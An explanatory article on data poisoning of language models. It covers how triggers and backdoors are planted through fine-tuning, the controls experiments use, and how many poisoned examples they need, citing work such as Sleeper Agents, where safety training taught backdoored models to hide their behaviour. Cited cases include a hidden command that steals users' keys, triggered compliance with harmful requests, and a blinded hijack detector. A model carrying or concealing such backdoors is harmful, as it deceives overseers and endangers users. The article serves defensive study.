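# Data poisoning as a research tool: how language models learn backdoors and preferences during fine-tuning

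## What is data poisoning, and why do researchers do it on purpose?

Data poisoning means adding chosen examples to a machine-learning model's training data so that the model learns something the rest of the data would not teach it. The term comes from computer security, where the person adding the examples is an attacker. Researchers have since adopted the method for experiments. They train a behaviour into a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and then measure whether the behaviour appears, on which prompts, and after how many examples.

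Many of these experiments take place during fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Companies use fine-tuning to turn a general text predictor into an assistant, and their customers use it to adapt that assistant to their own work. The training examples come from contractors, users, public datasets and other models. There are often too many for anyone to read, so it is useful to know how a few hundred poisoned examples can affect a model.

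### How fine-tuning works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its weights, usually billions of numbers, determine those probabilities. Pretraining sets the weights by running the model over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning carries on from there with a much smaller set of pairs, each consisting of a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens. For each pair the training program computes a loss:

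$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The loss is large when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6. The program then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and each shift is called a step. Each step uses a small batch of examples, and a full pass through the dataset is called an epoch, so 2,500 examples in batches of 25 make 100 steps per epoch.

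The sum runs over the answer only, as in the experiments in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026). Training never pushes the model to produce the prompt, but anything in the prompt that helps predict the answer can lower the loss. Poisoning exploits this. If every prompt containing a certain name comes with a peculiar kind of answer, the name helps predict the answer, and training can build that link into the weights.

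Full fine-tuning leaves every weight free to move, which is expensive for a large model. Many experiments use a cheaper method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in 2021. A layer of the model multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W_0$. LoRA freezes $W_0$ and adds a correction, the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

Only $A$ and $B$ change during training. Their shared inner dimension, the rank, limits how complex the correction can be. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a layer width of 4,096 and a rank of 8 as example values. With these values, $W_0$ contains 16,777,216 numbers, 256 times as many as the 65,536 in $A$ and $B$ combined. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues reduced the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000.

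Researchers have not settled how far LoRA and full fine-tuning teach a model the same thing. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide for practitioners, cites work in which a well-configured LoRA matched full fine-tuning using about 67% of the compute. But Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structure, so models with equal scores on a task may have changed in different ways. The choice of method can also affect backdoors. When Clarke and colleagues planted the same backdoor both ways, it disappeared in later epochs in most of the full fine-tuning runs. Descriptions of such experiments should therefore include the training method as well as the data.

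Prompt-and-answer pairs give the model one answer to imitate. Comparison data contains two answers to the same prompt, with a mark on the one that somebody judged better. Training on this data uses a different loss from the one above and moves the model towards answers like the marked ones. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts this as fine-tuning too. Comparison data can also be poisoned, for instance by marking the wrong answer.

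### Triggers, backdoors and traits

A poisoned example is a training example that someone inserts to teach the model something the rest of the data does not. It doesn't have to look wrong. In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues used examples that asked for the name of a bird, and each answer was a real bird's name that had gone out of use since the nineteenth century. A clean example contains neither the planted lesson nor any cue for it.

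The trait is whatever the experiment tries to plant, such as a behaviour, a preference or a persona. Some traits depend on a trigger, which is a feature of the input such as a name or a phrase. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present. Early triggers were single words or marks, but Li and colleagues list later ones that include long templates, whole topics and cues in another language. They suggest thinking of a trigger as a conditional pattern rather than a particular string. Other traits have no trigger and appear whatever the input, as when a model becomes generally more willing to help with harmful requests after further training.

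"Preference" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean a disposition of the model, such as naming the owl whenever someone asks for its favourite animal, or speaking warmly of a particular politician. It can also refer to training material, since many papers call the marked pairs of answers described above "preference data". "Comparison data" is a clearer name for this material, because researchers can plant a liking for owls with ordinary prompt-and-answer pairs, and can use poisoned comparisons to plant a backdoor that has nothing to do with likes and dislikes.

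### What the attacker wants and what the researcher wants

An attacker needs the planted behaviour to appear when triggered and the model to look normal the rest of the time, since an owner who notices something odd will not release it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) includes both conditions in its description of the attacker. Li and colleagues add other aims from the literature: to make the behaviour survive later training, weaken the model's refusals, or transfer the behaviour to other languages and model families. The attacker also has to do this from outside, often with no access beyond the chance to insert some training examples.

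A researcher controls the poison, the clean data, the training run and the tests, and needs to hide the poison only when studying concealment. The planted trait can be trivial, which helps because a trivial trait does little damage and is easy to count. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, chose gibberish as the planted behaviour in one set of experiments partly because it offered a "clear, measurable objective". A toy dataset in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don’t Inoculate Everything* (2026) consists of helpful French answers written entirely in capital letters.

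Researchers who poison a model on purpose know what is wrong with it, so they can check whether safety training fixes it. If nobody knows a model's original fault, good behaviour after training could mean that the fault has gone or that the tests missed it. With a planted backdoor, the researcher can type in the trigger and see whether the bad behaviour remains. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) did this in *Sleeper Agents* and found that adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts that provoke the bad behaviour, could teach the model to recognise its trigger more precisely and so hide the behaviour better. Someone who didn't know the trigger might have concluded that the training had removed the behaviour.

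Researchers also plant backdoors to test detection methods. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger from the model itself. Because researchers know which models have a planted backdoor and what its trigger is, they can check whether the reconstruction matches and count any alarm on a model without a backdoor as false.

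A researcher who knows what went into the data still doesn't know what the model learned from it. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* compares models with planted backdoors to a control model fine-tuned on clean data. The two kinds scored about the same on three standard tests of reasoning and common sense. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the backdoored models scored anywhere from 7.5 points below the control to 10 points above it. The poisoning had unintentionally changed the models' behaviour on prompts without the trigger.

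Data poisoning began as a form of attack. Security researchers first worried about spam filters, whose training data a spammer could corrupt, as Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) recount in *BadNets*. Their paper extended the idea to neural networks for images. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits to misread any digit with one bright pixel in the corner, while its error on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, too little for a routine test to reveal. They also built a road-sign detector that mistook more than 90% of stop signs with a small sticker for speed-limit signs. Both attacks assumed an attacker who controlled the whole training process. Later that year, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) showed that poisoned data was enough. Around 50 poisoned photographs, added to some 600,000 ordinary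 ones, made a face-recognition system identify wearers of a certain pair of glasses as somebody else more than 90% of the time. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, applied the attack to models that follow written instructions. With 100 mislabelled examples, they got a model to rate hostile sentences mentioning James Bond as positive 92.8% of the time, on tasks that had not been poisoned. They also used the attack to study learning, noting that 100 examples could make a model treat even the phrase "this talentless actor" as praise, despite what it had learned in pretraining. Researchers have since taken more interest in what poisoning shows about learning. They have asked whether safety training removes a backdoor, and how the number of poisoned examples needed changes with model size (hardly at all in the experiments of Souly and colleagues,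 where about 250 documents were enough for every model). Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, describe poisoning papers as "isolated, controlled data attribution studies", that is, measurements of how much of a given kind of data produces a given change in the model.

### A rhyming model, step by step

An invented case shows how such an experiment runs. The trait is answering in rhyme. The trigger is the name Rosalind.

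The researcher first writes the poisoned set, 500 everyday questions in which the user gives her name as Rosalind, each with a correct answer in rhymed couplets. For example, Rosalind asks how to descale a kettle, and the answer explains in couplets how to do it with vinegar. The clean set has 2,000 similar questions with answers in plain prose. Half of these mention a different name and half mention none. Without the other names, "Rosalind" would be the only name in the data, and the model could fit the examples equally well by rhyming for anyone who gives a name.

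The researcher shuffles the two sets together and fine-tunes the model for three epochs in batches of 25, which makes 300 steps. The researcher then tests the model on 200 questions that are not in the training data. The model answers each question once with Rosalind's name in the prompt, once with an unrelated name or none, and once with a similar name such as Rosalie or Rosamund. A judge, which may be a second language model, marks every answer as rhyme or prose.

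| Test prompts | Answers in rhyme | Answers in prose | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 with "Rosalind" | 172 | 28 | Attack success rate: 172/200 = 86% |
| 200 with another name or none | 4 | 196 | Clean accuracy: 196/200 = 98% |
| 200 with "Rosalie" or "Rosamund" | 58 | 142 | Near-trigger accuracy: 142/200 = 71% |

Attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the planted behaviour appears. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered prompts on which the model behaves normally. Near-trigger accuracy is the share of prompts with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally. Souly and colleagues use all three to evaluate a model that switches from English to German when triggered. In earlier work on face recognition, Chen and colleagues took a measurement similar to near-trigger accuracy. They recorded how often the wrong pair of glasses activated the backdoor,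 and said the rate should be zero.

The rhyming model rhymed in response to 29% of the near-miss prompts, so it has probably learned something closer to "names that begin with Rosa" than to one specific name. The first two numbers alone would have suggested a backdoor tied only to that name. The researcher could make the trigger more specific by adding prose answers for Rosalie and Rosamund to the clean set. Many published experiments don't test near misses. Clarke and colleagues acknowledge that, with one exception, their control prompts contained nothing that resembled the trigger.

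A clean accuracy of 98% means that the model answers other people in prose 98% of the time, not that 98% of its answers are correct. A model could score well on this measure while getting worse at everything else, so Souly and colleagues also ran their poisoned models through ordinary capability tests and compared the scores with those of a model fine-tuned without poison.

### Controls, and the mistakes they prevent

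The most obvious explanation for the numbers in the table is that 500 rhymed examples taught the model to rhyme for Rosalind, but several less interesting explanations could produce much the same numbers.

The model may already have rhymed before it was poisoned, since some of the test prompts might ask for a birthday message and many models write verse for birthdays anyway. The researcher therefore gives the same prompts to the model as it was before fine-tuning. If that model rhymes on 12 of the 200 prompts with Rosalind's name, or 6%, training has raised the rate by 80 percentage points rather than 86. The trigger can also have an effect of its own. When Gu and colleagues put their sticker on road signs, the accuracy of a network trained on clean data fell from 90.0% to 82.0% because the sticker made the signs harder to recognize. The poisoned network's accuracy fell to 1.3%, which is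 clear evidence of a backdoor, but eight points of that drop came from the sticker itself.

When poisoning has a small effect, the result depends on the baseline. In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues measured how often models gave harmful or hostile answers. The rate was 4.3% for the model before fine-tuning and 6.7% for a model fine-tuned only on poisoned examples. However, they tested each fine-tuned model at the epoch where it behaved worst, and models fine-tuned only on clean examples reached 5.4% when chosen the same way. Nearly half of the apparent rise could therefore come from the choice of epoch. In this case, it is useful to compare the poisoned model with one that went through the same fine-tuning without the poison, as well as with the original model.

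The judge may be wrong, too. Many studies have counted a success only when the model produces one exact sentence. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a 2026 re-examination of methods for removing backdoors, describes a backdoor whose planted behaviour was a fixed refusal beginning "I am sorry". After an attempted repair, the exact sentence appeared in only about two thirds of the answers, so the repair seemed to have partly worked. But 58 of 256 answers now began with some variation of "We are sorry", and when all refusals were counted, the backdoor still fired about 99% of the time. Using a language model as the judge avoids this problem but introduces other errors, so somebody has to check its decisions by hand. The same post compares its automatic judge with 280 hand-labelled answers. The two disagreed on 24, and on a second look the judge had been wrong in 13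 cases and the human in 11. The judge did worse in Clarke and colleagues' work on their nineteenth-century persona. Of 220 answers in which it had found the persona, a human reader found a coherent one in only 55.5%, and on a smaller sample a stricter reader accepted far fewer than the first. Rates from a lenient judge can still show which of two models has more of a trait, but they are too high as absolute figures.

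To find out whether the name matters, the researcher removes Rosalind's name from the prompts but keeps the 500 rhymed answers in the training set. A model trained on this set might rhyme occasionally for everybody, or never. If it rhymed for Rosalind as often as before, the trait would have spread without any trigger, and it would be wrong to call it a backdoor. Clarke and colleagues ran this control on a model that answered in German to anyone called Michael. They removed the names from all the training examples in nine versions of the experiment, including some in which the German rate had passed 90%, and the rate fell to 0% in every one.

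Training length is a less obvious confounder. Suppose the researcher wants to know what the 2,000 prose examples contribute and trains a second model on the 500 rhymed ones alone. Three epochs now take only 60 steps, against 300 for the mixture. If the second model rhymes less, the cause may be the missing prose or the shorter training. Training length can matter a great deal. In the James Bond experiment of Wan and colleagues, the success rate was 21.4% after two epochs and 92.8% after ten. Training on the small set for fifteen epochs would equalise the steps, but the model would see each rhymed example fifteen times instead of three, so the comparison would still be imperfect. Clarke and colleagues addressed this with two comparison runs. Their mixture of 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples trained for 8,210 steps and gave a German rate of 72%. Training on the same 5,000 poisoned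 examples alone for as many steps gave 0%. Training on a fresh set of 100,000 poisoned examples for nearly as many steps never gave more than 4%. These runs rule out both longer training and more poison as the explanation, at least for this mixture. Clarke and colleagues did not repeat the check for the intermediate mixtures.

Chance also affects the result. A random seed sets details of training such as the order of the examples, and two runs that differ only in their seed can give very different results. With 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones, three runs by Clarke and colleagues reached peak German rates of 30%, 0% and 0%. When Wan and colleagues spread their poison over 18 training tasks, the damage ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points across runs; with 36 tasks, it ranged from 42.9 to 46.0. The 86% in the rhyming example has a sampling error of roughly five points either way, but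 that covers only the chance variation in 200 test answers and doesn't include variation between training runs. If two more seeds gave 96 and 181 rhymed answers where the first gave 172, the mean would be 75%, and the spread would matter as much as the mean.

Researchers commonly use at least three random seeds, but this may not be enough because the runs usually share one dataset and one set of training choices. When Clarke and colleagues regenerated their data and changed one minor training setting, a mean rate fell from 58.7% to 36.7%. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* (2026) reports that planted backdoors are surprisingly sensitive to the optimizer (the rule that uses the loss to update the weights), other training settings and the choice of model. It recommends repeating such experiments while varying many of these factors before trusting a result.

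## How many poisoned examples does it take?

The rhyming experiment mixed 500 poisoned examples with 2,000 clean ones, so 20% of the data was poisoned. If the researcher added another 197,500 answers in prose, the same 500 examples would make up 0.25%. Whether the model would still learn to rhyme for Rosalind depends on whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data.

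Researchers who studied the poisoning of pretraining data usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. Large models then look safer than small ones, because developers train them on more text and the attacker would have to supply more poisoned documents. A common rule of thumb, called Chinchilla-optimal training, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter (another word for a weight). By this rule, a model with 600 million parameters needs 12 billion tokens, and one with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion. If a poisoned document has about 1,680 tokens, 0.1% of the data is roughly 7,000 documents for the small model and 155,000 for the large one.

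An early result gave reason to doubt this. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) reports experiments on a model trained on images paired with text. Shrinking the dataset from three million examples left the attack's success almost unchanged. The only clear exception was with 75 poisoned examples in a dataset of more than a million. This suggested that the attack needed some minimum number of poisoned examples, and that extra clean data made little difference above that.

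### The pretraining experiments

Souly and colleagues tested the assumption on language models in October 2025. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it at random. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount of text. They trained each of the eight combinations of model and dataset size with all three poison counts and three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

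Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger, which researchers can measure during pretraining. They couldn't measure a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests at that stage, because the model will continue harmful text anyway until later training teaches it to refuse.

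To measure gibberish, Souly and colleagues used perplexity, which comes from the same loss $L$ that training minimises:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L/T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the text. If every token is as hard to predict as a random pick from 50 equally likely options, the perplexity is 50. The researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly damaged.

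The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for every model size. The experiments didn't include any number in between, so fewer than 250 might be enough.

At 1,680 tokens each, 250 poisoned documents contain 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor worked about as well in the largest model, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at a similar stage of training, after seeing a similar number of poisoned documents. The timing was especially similar with 500 poisoned documents.

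These runs don't fully separate the effect of model size from that of clean text, since the larger models were also trained on more of it. More clean text might weaken a backdoor while a larger model might learn it from fewer examples, and these effects could cancel out. The extra runs at half and double the data help a little, because they vary the amount of clean text fourfold at the same model size. The fine-tuning experiments vary it much more.

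### The fine-tuning experiments

For fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available assistant from Meta that normally refuses harmful requests. They tried to make it comply when a trigger phrase followed the request. Each dataset contained ordinary instructions with helpful answers, harmful questions with refusals, and harmful questions with the trigger and a compliant answer. Every dataset had as many harmful questions with the trigger as without it, so a dataset of 1,000 examples with 100 poisoned ones also had 100 refusals and 800 ordinary instructions. The refusals serve the same purpose as the prose answers for other names in the rhyming experiment. Because each extra poisoned example came with an extra refusal, the experiment never varied the poison alone.

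The datasets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the model went through each dataset once, in batches of 32. Souly and colleagues repeated every setting five times and reported the median. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack success rate was about the same at every dataset size. Clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy stayed high. They examined one model more closely, which had 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000. It complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests, with a clean accuracy of 100% and a near-trigger accuracy of 93%.

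The same model got worse at ordinary tasks, though probably not because of the poison. Its score on 100 easy science questions fell from 95% before fine-tuning to 75% after, but the score of a model fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples fell further, to 50%. Part of the drop came from the test's format, because the fine-tuned models often failed to answer with the letter of the right option.

Souly and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The size of the dataset again made little difference, though GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama. They couldn't tell why, because OpenAI does not publish the details of its fine-tuning method.

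The clearest counts come from another GPT-3.5-turbo experiment, in which the trigger made the model answer in German. Whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 training examples, the success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. The evidence is thinner than for Llama, with two or three runs per setting for the smaller datasets and only one for most settings with 100,000 examples.

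"Near-constant" leaves room for a small effect of dataset size, and Souly and colleagues tried to estimate it by fitting equations to their results. For the German backdoor they obtained

$$\text{ASR} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

where ASR is the attack success rate, $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples. Solving for the number needed to reach a success rate $s$ gives

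$$\beta = \frac{\ln\!\left[\ln(n/2)\,/\,\ln(1/s)\right]}{\ln(1/0.9)}$$

The number of poisoned examples needed grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of $n$. Increasing $n$ from 1,000 to 100,000 adds only about five. However, the equation underestimates the counts themselves. It predicts that 80% success takes 32 to 37 poisoned examples, but the actual runs needed 50 to 90. Souly and colleagues warn that many other functions would fit the same data.

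Other features of training had larger effects than the amount of clean data. One is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. On 1,000 examples, the German backdoor needed 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% at the lowest learning rate and 20 at the highest, which was 16 times as large. So the number of poisoned examples needed to plant a given backdoor in a given model is nearly constant only when the training method is fixed, and an attacker who only supplies data usually doesn't know the method.

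The order of the data also matters. In the main experiments, the poison was spread evenly through the data. When Souly and colleagues put it all at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed weakened the backdoor, and after 100,000 of them its success rate was close to zero. Poison at the end worked well if there were at least 100 examples. Putting only 20 at the end failed, even though 20 at the start had left some trace of the backdoor. Clean training beforehand apparently made the backdoor harder to learn, and more of it raised the number of poisoned examples needed. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this. Poison at the end had much less effect if the learning rate shrank towards zero during the run, as one would expect.

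### Why the number of examples might matter

Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data before it learns the backdoor. Their evidence comes from Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies saved throughout pretraining. Using one of these copies, the researchers resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from the halfway point and controlled exactly which batches contained poison. The planted behaviour was again a switch from English to German.

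One study varied how often a poisoned batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth) and what share of the examples in that batch were poisoned (10%, 25% or 50%). When the share was the same, the model needed about the same number of poisoned examples however much clean data came between the poisoned batches. When the share was higher, the model needed more poisoned examples.

The number of poisoned examples in each batch may explain this. A Pythia batch holds 1,024 examples, so 1,000 poisoned examples are spread over about ten training steps at 10% density, but only about two at 50%. If the poisoned examples in a batch all push the weights in much the same direction, the last few hundred add little to the first hundred, and the model has fewer steps in which to build on what it has already learned. In pretraining with 250 poisoned documents among billions of tokens, almost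 every one would be the only poisoned document in its batch, so they would be spread over nearly 250 steps.

In a further test, Souly and colleagues trained Pythia models on entirely poisoned batches, starting after 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 batches of pretraining and using the same learning rate each time. Every model had a strong backdoor after four batches, whether it had seen a quarter of its clean data or nearly all of it. Those four batches contained 4,096 poisoned examples, many more than the 250 documents that worked in the gibberish experiment. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but the contrast is what one would expect if the number of training steps matters more than the number of examples.

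The hypothesis is still a guess. One could test it directly by training models on the same poisoned examples in batches of different sizes, adjusting the learning rate to match, and checking whether the attack's success depends on the number of training steps. Souly and colleagues leave this for later work. They expect density to matter little in real attacks, where a batch would rarely contain many poisoned examples.

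### Do larger models need less poison?

If larger models learn more from each poisoned example, that would help explain why 250 documents were still enough for the 13-billion-parameter model. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of model size using 24 models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them poisoned, so no model was trained on more than 100 different poisoned examples. One kind of poison taught models to answer harmful questions, and another taught hostility towards Joe Biden. A third planted a backdoor that made models insert a security flaw into code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

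After five epochs, larger models had generally changed more. The trend was statistically significant for harmful answers (p = 0.001) and political bias (p = 0.022), but not for the code backdoor (p = 0.129), the only one of the three with a trigger. Google's Gemma 2 family was an exception, with larger versions apparently less affected. Without Gemma 2, the trend for the code backdoor also became significant, but excluding the family that doesn't fit a trend is a weak way to establish it. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 model may be unusually easy to poison.

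The dataset always had 5,000 examples, so the number and percentage of poisoned examples rose together, and we can't tell from these results which one matters. The results do support the idea that larger models learn more easily from poisoned examples. Wan and colleagues also found evidence for this: 100 poisoned examples gave a model with 3 billion parameters more than twice the error rate of one with 770 million.

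*Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023), by contrast, reports that larger models needed a higher share of poisoned data. The models classified emotions, and each trigger had several parts spread over different places in the prompt. Poisoning 3% of the data was enough for a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, while the versions with 13 and 30 billion needed at least 5% and 10%, respectively. The paper's explanation is that models with more parameters need more data to train. The finding is hard to reconcile with the other results, and the unusual trigger may partly explain the difference.

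Larger models probably learn many backdoors from fewer examples, but there are enough exceptions that it is unwise to assume this of a particular model. The fine-tuning results of Souly and colleagues don't depend on this, because they kept the model the same and found that a hundredfold increase in data made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

### Harder behaviours need more examples

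Producing gibberish, writing in German and complying with harmful requests are simple to describe, and the model already has the skills they require. An even simpler behaviour may need fewer examples. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to label prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack an AI system. The backdoor made it output the word for "harmless" whenever a certain phrase was present. When added to 546 clean examples, 15 poisoned ones gave an average success rate of 31%, 20 gave 73% and 24 gave 94%. With five poisoned examples, a model with 7 billion parameters reached 58%, while the smaller one was at zero.

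Even for this one-word behaviour, the number of poisoned examples needed depended on the LoRA's rank and the trigger. With 25 poisoned examples, the success rate was 100% for a LoRA of rank 16 and 53% for one of rank 8. A longer trigger made of common words lowered the success rate from 100% to 79%.

The contents of each example matter too. In *PoisonForge* (2026), ten poisoned examples taught models to insert a chosen name, place or other item into their answers on one type of task. The average success rate across 12 models was 57.7% when each example mentioned the item five times, but 26.0% when each mentioned it once. The number of examples alone is therefore a poor guide to how well poisoning will work. The type of item also made a difference. Models learned to insert years in general, including many that were not in the poisoned data, but had more trouble generalising from a few people's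 names.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, tested a backdoor in an agent, a model that acts by running commands. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters to carry out software tasks and, when the system date was in 2026, to also run a second command that sent the user's passwords and keys to an outside server. They repeated the fine-tuning 161 times, with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones, and counted the backdoor as installed if it appeared on at least 90% of triggered prompts.

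No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, and success became common only from about 1,000. That is more than ten times the number the German backdoor needed in GPT-3.5-turbo. The models, training methods and standards of success all differ, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the harder behaviour. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that 250 examples are enough for every backdoor.

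Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters and their share does not. Their best evidence is that 750 poisoned examples failed even when they made up 49% of the data. But the results grouped by share are less one-sided than this suggests:

| Poisoned share of the data | Runs with the backdoor installed | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 0 of 18 | 0% |
| 15–25% | 2 of 29 | 7% |
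| 25–35% | 22 of 48 | 46% |
| 35–45% | 6 of 17 | 35% |
| 45–55% | 12 of 25 | 48% |
| 55–65% | 17 of 20 | 85% |
| 65–100% | 4 of 4 | 100% |

Apart from one dip, success rises with the share of poisoned examples. This is partly because runs with a larger share also tended to have more poisoned examples, and the design can't fully separate the two effects. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues. Chance also had a large effect. In one setting with 2,000 poisoned examples, four runs that differed only in their seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%, with almost identical training losses. The experiment is convincing evidence that a large share isn't enough without a sufficient number of poisoned examples, but weaker evidence that a much larger clean dataset would offer no protection.

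Nobody has shown that 250 documents in the pretraining data could plant a behaviour like this in one of today's leading models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes this point about Souly and colleagues' work, in which the largest model was far smaller than the leading ones and the backdoor only made it produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the full training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, a gap they mention when explaining their decision to publish. In a small trial with a stand-in for safety training, about 100 corrective examples brought the success rate of the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo below 30%. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained command-line agents from poisoned pretraining data through to finished agents in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining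 Poisoning*, and 250 documents left no measurable backdoor in any of them.

### Where the proportion still matters

The near-constant count applies to backdoors. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything faces a different problem, as Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. They corrupted part of the pretraining data and measured how much the model's perplexity on clean text rose. The relative increase $\Delta$ followed a power law:

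$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the data, and $C$ and $a$ are constants fitted to the results. If $a$ were 2, as a simple smooth model of training predicts, doubling the poisoned share would quadruple the damage. The measured values of $a$ weren't whole numbers and changed with model size and training length, but in every case the damage depended on the poisoned share.

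This difference makes sense because general corruption affects the same predictions that clean data trains, so more clean data should weaken it. But a rare trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text, so clean examples do little to make the model unlearn what follows it.

Clean data can also determine whether a planted behaviour stays tied to its trigger. In the agent experiment of Pallakonda and colleagues, 63 runs installed the backdoor. Of the 36 models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 ran the extra command on no more than 2% of untriggered prompts. Of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones, only 7 did. The others had learned the behaviour without learning to limit it to triggered prompts, which would make them easy to catch.

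When the number of poisoned examples is close to the minimum needed for a backdoor, the amount of clean data can determine whether the backdoor appears. Clarke and colleagues found this with their model that answers Michael in German. With 500 poisoned examples and batches of 128, adding clean data lowered the German rate once batches averaged less than one poisoned example. With 1,500, the peak rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62% at every amount of clean data they tried, up to 400,000 examples. At 400,000, batches averaged only 0.48 poisoned examples, so sparse poison alone doesn't explain the decline with 500. Perhaps 500 examples taught the behavior too weakly for it to persist through the clean training steps between poisoned ones. In the same experiments, intermediate amounts of poison produced the backdoor only when clean data was added.

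## Can adding clean data make a backdoor stronger?

In most of the experiments described so far, clean data made little difference to a backdoor, weakened it, or kept it from appearing without its trigger. But in November 2026, Clarke and colleagues reported that a set of poisoned examples that teaches a model nothing on its own can produce a strong backdoor when mixed with clean examples. They call this homeopathic learning, after homeopathy's unsupported claim that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

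### The German number lists

The main experiment starts with two copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Clarke and colleagues told one copy, the teacher, to answer only in German, then asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A filter kept only answers that were plain lists of integers, so no training example contained a German word. The other copy, the student, trained on these lists without the instruction about German. If a student and teacher start from the same model, the student can pick up the teacher's trait from data that doesn't visibly show it, an effect called subliminal learning. The clean examples were lists that the original model wrote for users with other names or no name.

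To test a student, the researchers asked it ten ordinary questions, such as a request for a short story. Each question came with Michael's name, one of four other names, or no name, and a language classifier counted the German answers.

A student trained only on 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German. With 100,000 clean lists added, students answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and everyone else in English, although poisoned lists now made up under 5% of the data. The control runs described earlier rule out longer training or more poison as the cause.

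Clarke and colleagues also fixed the training set at 30,000 lists and varied the poisoned share. The German rate was 0% with no poison, peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison, and was 0% again when every list was poisoned. The position of the peak is uncertain because a second set of runs had its highest mean at 35%.

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) note in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* that published demonstrations of subliminal learning typically use tens of thousands of examples, and they argue that most of these serve to average out noise. So it isn't surprising that 5,000 lists had no effect. But a shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation, because 100,000 poisoned lists had almost no effect on Qwen3-8B either.

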